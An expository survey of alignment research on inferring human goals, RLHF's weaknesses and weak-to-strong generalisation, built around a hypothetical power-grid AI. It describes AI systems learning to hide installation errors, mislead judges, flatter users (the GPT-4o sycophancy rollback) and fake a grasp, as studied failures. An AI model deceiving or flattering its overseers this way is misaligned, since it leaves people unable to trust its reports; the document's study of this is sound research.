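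Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but do not prove, that the right account needs a lot of extra information. They point to psychology experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and did so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's mistakes would have to get such details right. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of a puzzle about gambles changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The result also depends on the programming language. The right account could be a single character in a specially designed language, but designing that language would require already knowing the right account.

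### Adding assumptions about people

People regularly infer each other's goals, and they are often right. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think a machine would need them too.

Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of using IRL to teach machines human values, doubted that the theorem matters much in practice. Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Russell thought it ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and had failed. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* that he had himself tried to lose to his young daughter at chess and failed. The moves alone don't show whether a player was trying to win or lose.

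I think Russell is right about the extreme cases, because assuming that people are at least somewhat rational is enough to rule out the operator who wants blackouts.

The remaining cases are harder because every explanation of them is believable. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A program that attributes everything to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

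Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases from data, so researchers wouldn't have to guess them. They simulated people moving around maps of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares in each map. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the odds of slipping. Including noisy versions of each, there were twelve kinds of simulated people. A neural network represented the planner *p*, and the program adjusted both the network and its estimates of the rewards to reproduce the behaviour.

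The theorem implies that this can't work without further assumptions, so the researchers tried two. In one version, the program received the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 maps, learned the biases from those, and used these biases to infer the rewards on the rest. In the other, it received no true rewards, but the researchers first trained the network to imitate perfect planners, which built in the assumption that people are nearly rational. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goal.

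| What the method assumes | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67% |
| People are rational with random noise | 80% |
| Biases are unknown, but the goals on most maps are known | 90% |
| Biases are unknown, but people are nearly rational | 85–86% |
| Biases are unknown, with neither extra assumption | about 0% |

Learning a person's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the method failed without an extra assumption, as one would expect from the theorem. The neural network also planned less accurately than an exact planning program. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the exact program recovered 98 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered 86 or 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact program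 averaged only 72 per cent across all twelve kinds of simulated person.

The larger limitation is that the experiment involved no real people, and each simulated person had the same bias on every map. The grid company could probably find tasks on which it knows what its planners want, such as daily scheduling, but their mistakes there may be very different from their mistakes about the year 2055. Real people's behaviour also changes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's behaviour is fixed, and studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning. Shah told Daniel Filan in an interview that he no longer agreed with his original motivation, which was that a superintelligent system would maximise some fixed function, so people had to give it the right one.

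### Letting the machine ask

An AI that doubts its guess about people's goals has a reason to ask before it acts. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built this uncertainty into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. A robot that learns that someone wants coffee will fetch it without wanting to drink any, because it doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own.

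The game also changes how the human should behave. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. A human working alone would make two paperclips. From this, the robot could infer only that paperclips are worth more than staples. With no other information, it would estimate a paperclip's value at about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 points on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Ordinary IRL does not account for this kind of teaching, because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

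For years researchers could solve such games only in tiny worlds. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Only the human sees the blueprint, so the assistant predicts what the finished house will look like and what the human will do next. It then searches for helpful moves, much as AlphaGo Zero searched for good moves in Go. When a player broke one misplaced block, the assistant could work out the error and remove the other misplaced blocks. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

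Russell has argued that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. They remove one serious fault of RLHF, because the assistant's reward depends on the real goal rather than the human's approval, so it gains nothing by fooling the human. But the assistant still needs a model of the human to interpret what they do. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs from recordings of five people working from known blueprints, and found that models which assumed near-perfect play predicted real players badly. If the model is wrong, asking more questions can make the assistant confidently wrong. The AI that watched the spare power station put the odds at 35 to 1 that the operator cared about blackouts, and it would have reached the same odds if the operator had been following an old rule that nobody had reviewed.

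The game also assumes that the human knows the goal, as does *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a recent paper in this line of work. That assumption holds for a player with a blueprint, but the grid's managers have no blueprint for the country's electricity in thirty years. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption more generally, arguing that people construct many of their preferences and that some of their values cannot be measured on one scale. An assistant could still usefully ask the managers how many blackouts they would accept to save a billion euros, but they might make up their answer on the spot.

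### Borrowing the human account of mistakes

Armstrong suggested in his post on normative assumptions that language models may already contain much of what is missing according to the theorem. Human writing is full of judgements about what people wanted and where they went wrong, and a model trained on it learns them. Armstrong told GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, that Kasparov had made a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The model's answer was that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoyment than about winning.

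A reader who repeated the test got similar answers from a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, but mostly useless ones from the original version. The feedback may therefore partly explain why the answers were sensible. Another commenter doubted that text contains people's true reward functions, since these are complex and hard to put into words.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices between gambles, using nearly 10,000 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choices that pay best on average, but at only 0.48 with the choices people made. Yet when asked to infer someone's preferences from their choices, GPT-4o gave answers that correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. People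 also assume that others are more rational than they really are, and the models had picked up the same assumption.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well predict people better. But Christiano's argument implies that better prediction would still not show which choices are mistakes. Language models do provide the ordinary human view of what counts as a mistake, which is enough to reject the idea that the operator secretly wants blackouts and to handle many everyday cases.

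A language model is less help where people have no settled view. If the company's records show a planner leaving the north dependent on a single power line, the model can infer that the planner overlooked the danger, as almost anyone would. If the records show planners giving little weight to blackouts thirty years away, some people will call that short-sighted and others a reasonable preference for the present. An AI that has read both sides still has to decide which view to follow when it plans the grid.

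## Why does human feedback stop being a reliable signal?

RLHF avoids some of the guesswork of inferring goals from behaviour, because people say directly which output they prefer. But Paul Christiano, who helped introduce the method at OpenAI, told reporters in October 2026 that it is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit.

Human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the judge. When the judge understands the work, what looks good mostly is good. The less the judge understands, the more often the two differ, and training on the judge's scores tends to steer the system toward work that looks better than it is.

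### Choosing the best-looking plan

Suppose the grid company's AI writes redesigns and a panel of engineers scores them. Out of every 1,000 plans, 999 are sound. The other one leaves out necessary reserve capacity, and the engineers miss the flaw. They score it above every sound plan because leaving out that capacity saves billions.

If the company asks for *n* plans and builds the one with the highest score, it builds a flawed plan whenever the batch contains at least one. The chance of that is

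$$1-0.999^{\,n}$$

| Plans to choose from | Chance of choosing a flawed one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The panel is equally good in every row, and it may rank the sound plans perfectly. The company has only given it more plans to choose from, which is natural when plans are easy to produce. If the engineers understood less, so that one plan in 100 could fool them, the company would have even odds of picking a flawed plan with 69 plans instead of 693.

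Reinforcement learning selects more strongly than this, because it makes high-scoring plans more common in the next batch. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, calls this adverse selection. Judges penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so a system that began with accidental misrepresentations can end up producing sophisticated ones, even if nobody built in a wish to deceive. Whether the system would also come to want high scores for their own sake is a separate question, about inner alignment.

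Judges do not have to be perfect to avoid this. If no score is wrong by more than one point, the winning plan can be at most two points worse than the best one, even in a batch of ten million. Wentworth makes a similar point in the dialogue, that a reward model can be slightly wrong as long as it is roughly right everywhere. The other speaker is not convinced, and recalls deciding at 20 to maximise the number of pages read per day, then drifting towards easier books. But that example seems to support Wentworth's point, since a page count badly overstates the value of easy books.

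### Over-optimising a reward model

In practice, a reward model does most of the scoring, and it makes mistakes of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a system is optimised harder for a high score. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. Smaller "proxy" models learned from its choices between pairs of answers. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

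To measure how far the language model had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that appears in the RLHF penalty:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}$$

For each answer *y*, the formula takes the logarithm of the new system's probability of giving it divided by the old system's, then averages over the new system's answers. If the probabilities haven't changed, the divergence is zero. If a system used to answer "yes" half the time and now does so 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

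The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to picking the best of *n* and another to reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here *R* is the gold score's gain over the starting system. The number α describes the early improvement and β the later damage, and both differ by method. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, picking the best of about 150 answers by proxy score would give the highest gold score, and picking the best of 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer. The second curve peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a company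 that watched only that score would think the system was steadily improving.

The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models reduced the damage, as shown by their smaller β, and so did more comparisons once there were at least about 2,000. In these experiments, the KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping the training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

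Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in the gold score to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the error varies as much as the true quality does, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average, but a higher score still means a better answer.

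The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a system directly on people's choices, when GPT-4 judges the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for how the effect depends on the amount of feedback.

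For the grid redesign, the experiment's main limitation is that its gold model is right by definition. More comparisons bring the proxy closer to the gold model, but with human judges they would bring it closer to the judges' views, including their mistakes. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves this out, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

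### Judges who see only part of the work

The people judging the robot hand knew what grasping a ball means, but they could not see enough to tell whether the hand had done it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF learns from judges with such an incomplete view.

In their model, a sequence of events *s* has a true value *G*(*s*), but the judge sees only an observation *o*(*s*), such as a log file. The judge forms a belief *B* about what might have happened and compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. With unlimited data, ordinary RLHF then learns the score

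$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

This is the value that the events appear to have, and the trained system maximises it.

One of their examples is an AI that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 points, a failure shown in the log −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. The installation works 60 per cent of the time. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried, so the judge values an empty log at −0.6.

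| What the AI does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF therefore teaches the AI to hide errors. With these numbers, the AI would get a higher score for leaving them visible only if the judge suspected that more than 83 per cent of empty logs hid a failure.

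Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A very suspicious judge can cause the opposite fault, which they call overjustification. For example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the judge takes that silence as a sign of laziness, the AI learns to fill the log with unwanted detail. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next week.

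A theorem shows that at least one of these faults must appear whenever RLHF prefers other behaviour to the behaviour that is truly best. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and it describes only the highest-scoring behaviour, which real training may never reach. But it holds even with a judge who knows exactly what is valuable and errs only about what happened.

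Engineers could try to correct for this by modelling what the judge sees and believes. In four small simulated cases, that led to the best behaviour three times, one of them by luck, while ordinary RLHF failed in all four. But this method cannot recover some of the missing information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI had switched off error messages, so engineers can learn only an average of the two cases' values from the judge's choices. As with splitting behaviour into goals and mistakes, more data of the same kind would not help.

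The grid panel would be in the same position, since it would see a report and some simulations instead of thirty years of events.

### Evidence from human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training small language models on two tasks and asking people to judge their answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew which answers were correct.

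One version of the reading model was trained with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, and the other with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments.

| Task | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
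| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved on either task. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that often passed the few tests the students thought of but failed others. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become lazier.

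These results are weaker evidence that RLHF teaches models to fool people than they first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the training code. It cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model could not learn to answer correctly. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could not assess whether an answer was correct.

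When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults for the general reward and used a newer language model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They also found that the program had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the part with human judges.

The original study is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF on tasks that people can judge. It might still suggest what happens on tasks they cannot judge, because a reward model that never sees the passage is in much the same position as a panel that cannot follow a grid plan. Even that reading is shaky, because when Chandna and colleagues withheld the missing information again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose.

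They do not dispute that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

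OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

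The feedback failed because what pleases someone in the moment can differ from what they would approve of on reflection. Sycophancy is not hard for people to recognise, so this was an easy case, and OpenAI could correct the mistake in less than a week.

Replacing the grid company's panel with an AI judge would not solve the problem. A better judge might be fooled by one plan in a million instead of one in a thousand, but the stronger system could also produce more plans and search them more thoroughly. Christiano expects people to need AI to review other AI systems, because much of AI development will soon be very hard for people to follow. BetaKit notes that relying on AI reviewers brings its own risks.

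### Is checking easier than doing?

The main counterargument is that checking work is usually much easier than doing it, so judges can supervise systems considerably more capable than they are. Leike made this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Employers spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working, and if those assessments were uninformative, promotions would be random. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that engineers take years to build a site like Instagram, while almost anyone can quickly check whether it works.

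Leike's most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 per cent of the time, not far above the 62.5 per cent expected if each had accepted a quarter of them at random. The committees could also agree and be wrong, because reviewers can make the same mistakes.

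Leike accepts that there are exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Shops sell plenty of useless nutritional supplements because customers would need a laboratory to test them. It is easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Leike also warns that work designed to fool the checker may be much harder to check, and that reviewing code may be harder than writing it if the reviewer cannot safely run it.

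Wentworth thinks that checking a solution is usually no easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that using computer science to show otherwise is nearly circular, because the argument concerns problems that people chose for having easily checked solutions. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

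One reader replied that a customer who receives an incomprehensible program can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Similarly, a customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one if the pile is too close to six inches for anyone to measure the difference. Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary, who looks for work that the customer will wrongly believe is clear.

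Wentworth also said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. The reader agreed for arbitrary software, but pointed out that a specific security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. In a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, even lay people could quickly recognise the tricks when someone explained them. AI-written critiques rest on the hope that people can likewise confirm a flaw once an AI points it out. Another reader objected that confirming one hole after another never shows that there are none left.

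In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth wrote that his main disagreement with Christiano is over whether checking is generally easy, as he thinks Christiano believes. Wentworth believes that most of the things in his house, including his keyboard and refrigerator, are worse than they need to be in ways he never thought to check. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. A reader responded that looking into popular products more often reveals clever ideas that a buyer would never have thought of. Both can be true, because competition improves only the features that buyers notice.

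Sorting the examples shows where each side is strongest.

| Task | Who is closer to right? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a Sudoku | Leike | The rules say exactly what counts as a solution |
| Scheduling power stations | Leike | Engineers can test the program on past days |
| Choosing a phone | Mostly Leike | Buyers learn a lot by using it, but may miss some faults |
| Reviewing a research paper | Both | Reviewers catch many errors, but often cannot tell whether the result is true |
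| Certifying that software is secure | Wentworth | The checker has to rule out every possible attack |
| Judging one part of a failed product with 100 parts | Wentworth | Nobody may know which part caused the failure |
| Redesigning the grid | Wentworth | Nobody can test the whole plan or list every way it could fail |

Checking is easier when there are clear rules or quick tests, or when missing a few flaws does little harm. It is harder when one missed flaw could ruin everything and the checker does not know what to look for. Training makes checking harder still, because it optimises work over millions of attempts to win the approval of one particular judge. Most of Leike's everyday examples involve work that has not been optimised in this way.

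The grid company could take the reader's advice and send back any plan that its engineers can't follow. This would catch some bad plans, but it would also rule out good ones that depend on ideas the engineers don't understand, and those may be the reason for using a superhuman AI. The engineers could also approve a bad plan that seems clear only because it leaves out the complication that will cause the blackout in year nineteen.

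## Does a strong model trained by a weak supervisor learn the right thing?

The grid company's engineers will misjudge some redesigns, and a system that learns from their judgements may learn their mistakes too. But it could also become better than they are at assessing plans. Before anyone trains it for this task, a large model has already learned from a huge amount of text about power stations, weather, contracts and blackouts, and it may already have a good internal concept of a sound plan. The engineers' labels would then only have to pick out that concept, not teach it, and labels that are usually right might be enough.

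Suppose the engineers label 1,000 plans and get 900 right. The model could learn to approve plans that are sound, which agrees with 900 of the labels, or plans that an engineer would approve, which agrees with all 1,000. The second rule fits the labels better, but a model that learns it judges no better than the engineers do. Researchers hope the model will learn the first rule anyway, because soundness is a simple pattern given what the model already knows, while the engineers' mistakes are a long list of exceptions. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a strong model does better than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from.

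### Small models in place of people

Nobody can yet test this with people supervising a model that surpasses them at everything, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the people. For each task, these OpenAI researchers trained a small model on true labels and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They trained a large model on the small model's labels. Then they trained another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

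$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with true labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 70 per cent, and the strong model trained on true labels 80 per cent. The PGR is then (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor, and 1 if it did as well as the model trained on true labels.

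The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. The first used 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions about topics such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. The third was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred, which is what a reward model does in RLHF.

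| Task | PGR from simply training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0 with the weakest supervisors to above 40% when the two models were close in size | Going up in several small steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one |
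| Human preferences | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, though they were trained only to copy them. The result was weakest on human preferences, the task closest to alignment. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models, but did not explain why preferences were so much harder than the language questions.

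A positive PGR also doesn't prove that the supervision helped. PGR compares the trained student with its supervisor, but the strong model may have been better than both before training on the weak labels. If the strong model in the example had scored 75 per cent before that training, the weak labels would have made it worse, and its PGR would still be 0.5. Some chess models did get worse after learning from a much weaker supervisor.

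### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement came from a change to the training target on the language questions. Normally the target for each question is the supervisor's probability *f<sub>w</sub>* that the answer is yes. Burns and colleagues mixed in the student's own answer:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\,f_w+\alpha\,\hat f$$

Here *f̂* is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no, and α is its weight. For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives yes a probability of 30 per cent and the student's answer rounds to yes, the target at α = 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training strengthens the student's disagreement. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. AI agents that searched for better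 methods have since reached a PGR of 97 per cent.

The method works only if the student's confident disagreements are mostly right. It also relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be yes. Half the answers in these datasets are yes, so the researchers treated the half of each batch that the student rated highest as yes. The grid company doesn't know what share of possible redesigns is sound, and could estimate it only from the labels of the engineers whose errors it wants to correct.

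### Correct labels, but only for easy cases

A supervisor could label only the cases it understands, instead of labelling everything badly. The engineers can judge a substation or a five-year plan for one town. The company could train the model on those judgements alone and hope that what it learns carries over to the national redesign. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used school and university questions to test whether models trained on easy questions can answer hard ones. Their measure resembles PGR but starts from the untrained strong model, so it shows whether the training helped. If a model answers 50 per cent of hard questions untrained, 68 per cent after training on easy ones and 70 per cent after training on hard ones, easy training has recovered 90 per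 cent of the gap. In most of their experiments with open models of up to 70 billion parameters, easy data recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap, sometimes with only ten examples in the prompt. Training on easy questions could even work better than training on hard ones when the hard ones had more labelling errors, for instance 20 per cent compared with 10.

The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the questions the model saw and the test questions grew. On university science questions, the model recovered 74 per cent of the gap after seeing questions for 13- and 14-year-olds, but 57 per cent after seeing those for 8- and 9-year-olds. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had met some of the test questions in pretraining. They also had to use questions with known answers, and they caution that the results may not carry over to problems such as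 open questions in science, where almost no amount of human effort produces a reliable label.

A model that judges answers may generalise from easy problems to hard ones better than a model that writes them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. The researchers trained an evaluator on levels 1 to 3 to tell whether each step of a solution was correct, then used its scores to train a model on all five levels. The evaluator had seen no answers to the hard problems. The resulting model solved 34.0 per cent of a 500-problem test, compared with 33.0 per cent for the best earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, which had human answers for every level.

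Most of that success came from the easy problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent on levels 4 and 5, or about three more problems. The evaluator was more useful for choosing among answers. When a larger model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem and the evaluator weighted their votes, accuracy reached 52.5 per cent, against 46 per cent at best for a plain majority vote over 256 solutions. Sun and colleagues found that this weighting helped more on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

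Burns and colleagues got a more discouraging result with chess. They trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, and the models improved on somewhat harder ones. On the hardest puzzles, rated above 2000, the models did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse.

### What pretraining provides

Theoretical work from 2026 supports the idea that the supervisor points at something the student already has. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a simplified model in which learning a concept means finding the right direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing there, even from true labels, because it starts almost at right angles to the answer and random noise swamps the faint signal. Pretraining helps by starting it near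 the right direction. If *r* is the distance between the student's direction and the right one, the pull of the weak labels towards the truth is then at least

$$\mu r^2-\varphi r$$

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student in, and φ is a limit on how far the supervisor's systematic errors can pull it aside. This expression is positive only while *r* is greater than φ/μ. The student is therefore sure to improve until it comes within that distance of the truth, and after that the guarantee runs out. More labels from the same supervisor leave φ as it was. Halving the supervisor's bias would halve the distance.

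Yao and colleagues also repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on hundreds of versions of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proved a related result for reward models. It assumes that pretraining has narrowed the search from *d* dimensions to a much smaller number *s*, but hasn't found the right direction among them. Training on weak labels then finds that direction, and the number of labels required grows roughly as *s*<sup>3/2</sup>, however large *d* is. The proof also assumes that the weak supervisor's own direction is almost exactly right, so it would cover a supervisor that makes a few mistakes about soundness but not one that has confused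 soundness with a reassuring report.

Too many weak labels can also harm the student. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a student and a teacher of exactly the same kind, both fitting straight-line relationships to data. The student beats its teacher only if it sees an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. With too few it learns too little, and with too many it can reproduce the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues had earlier found that their students often improved at first, then got worse as they fitted the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping each language student at its best point would have added about 15 points to the PGR, but finding that point required true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels.

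### Throwing out the bad labels

If the supervisor's bias limits the student, it makes sense to remove the labels that carry that bias. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak teacher's answer was right from the activity in the teacher's last layer just as it finished answering. They trained the network on questions with known answers, then applied it to other question sets and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. The percentages below show the share of test questions each student got right.

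| Task and student | Teacher | Student, no training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |

Students trained on filtered labels did nearly as well as those trained on true labels, even in mathematics, where the teacher got fewer than 1 in 20 test problems right. But filtering partly turns the weak-to-strong problem back into the easy-to-hard one. On general knowledge with the smallest Qwen teacher, 98 per cent of the labels that survived filtering were correct, so the student was mostly learning from correct answers to questions the teacher could handle.

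Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the trust scores carried over to new questions of the same type but got worse when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The grid company could train a similar filter on its engineers' past judgements about schedules, but the redesign is a different type of task. The company also can't read an engineer's brain activity, so it would have to rely on outward signs such as the engineer's stated confidence. In the experiments with model teachers, confidence was usually a less reliable guide.

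### When the preferences come from somewhere else

Most of these experiments test the student on the same sort of data that the supervisor labelled. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used small Llama and Qwen reward models to teach larger ones to predict human preferences, then tested the students on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The datasets differed in their prompts, answer style and annotation methods.

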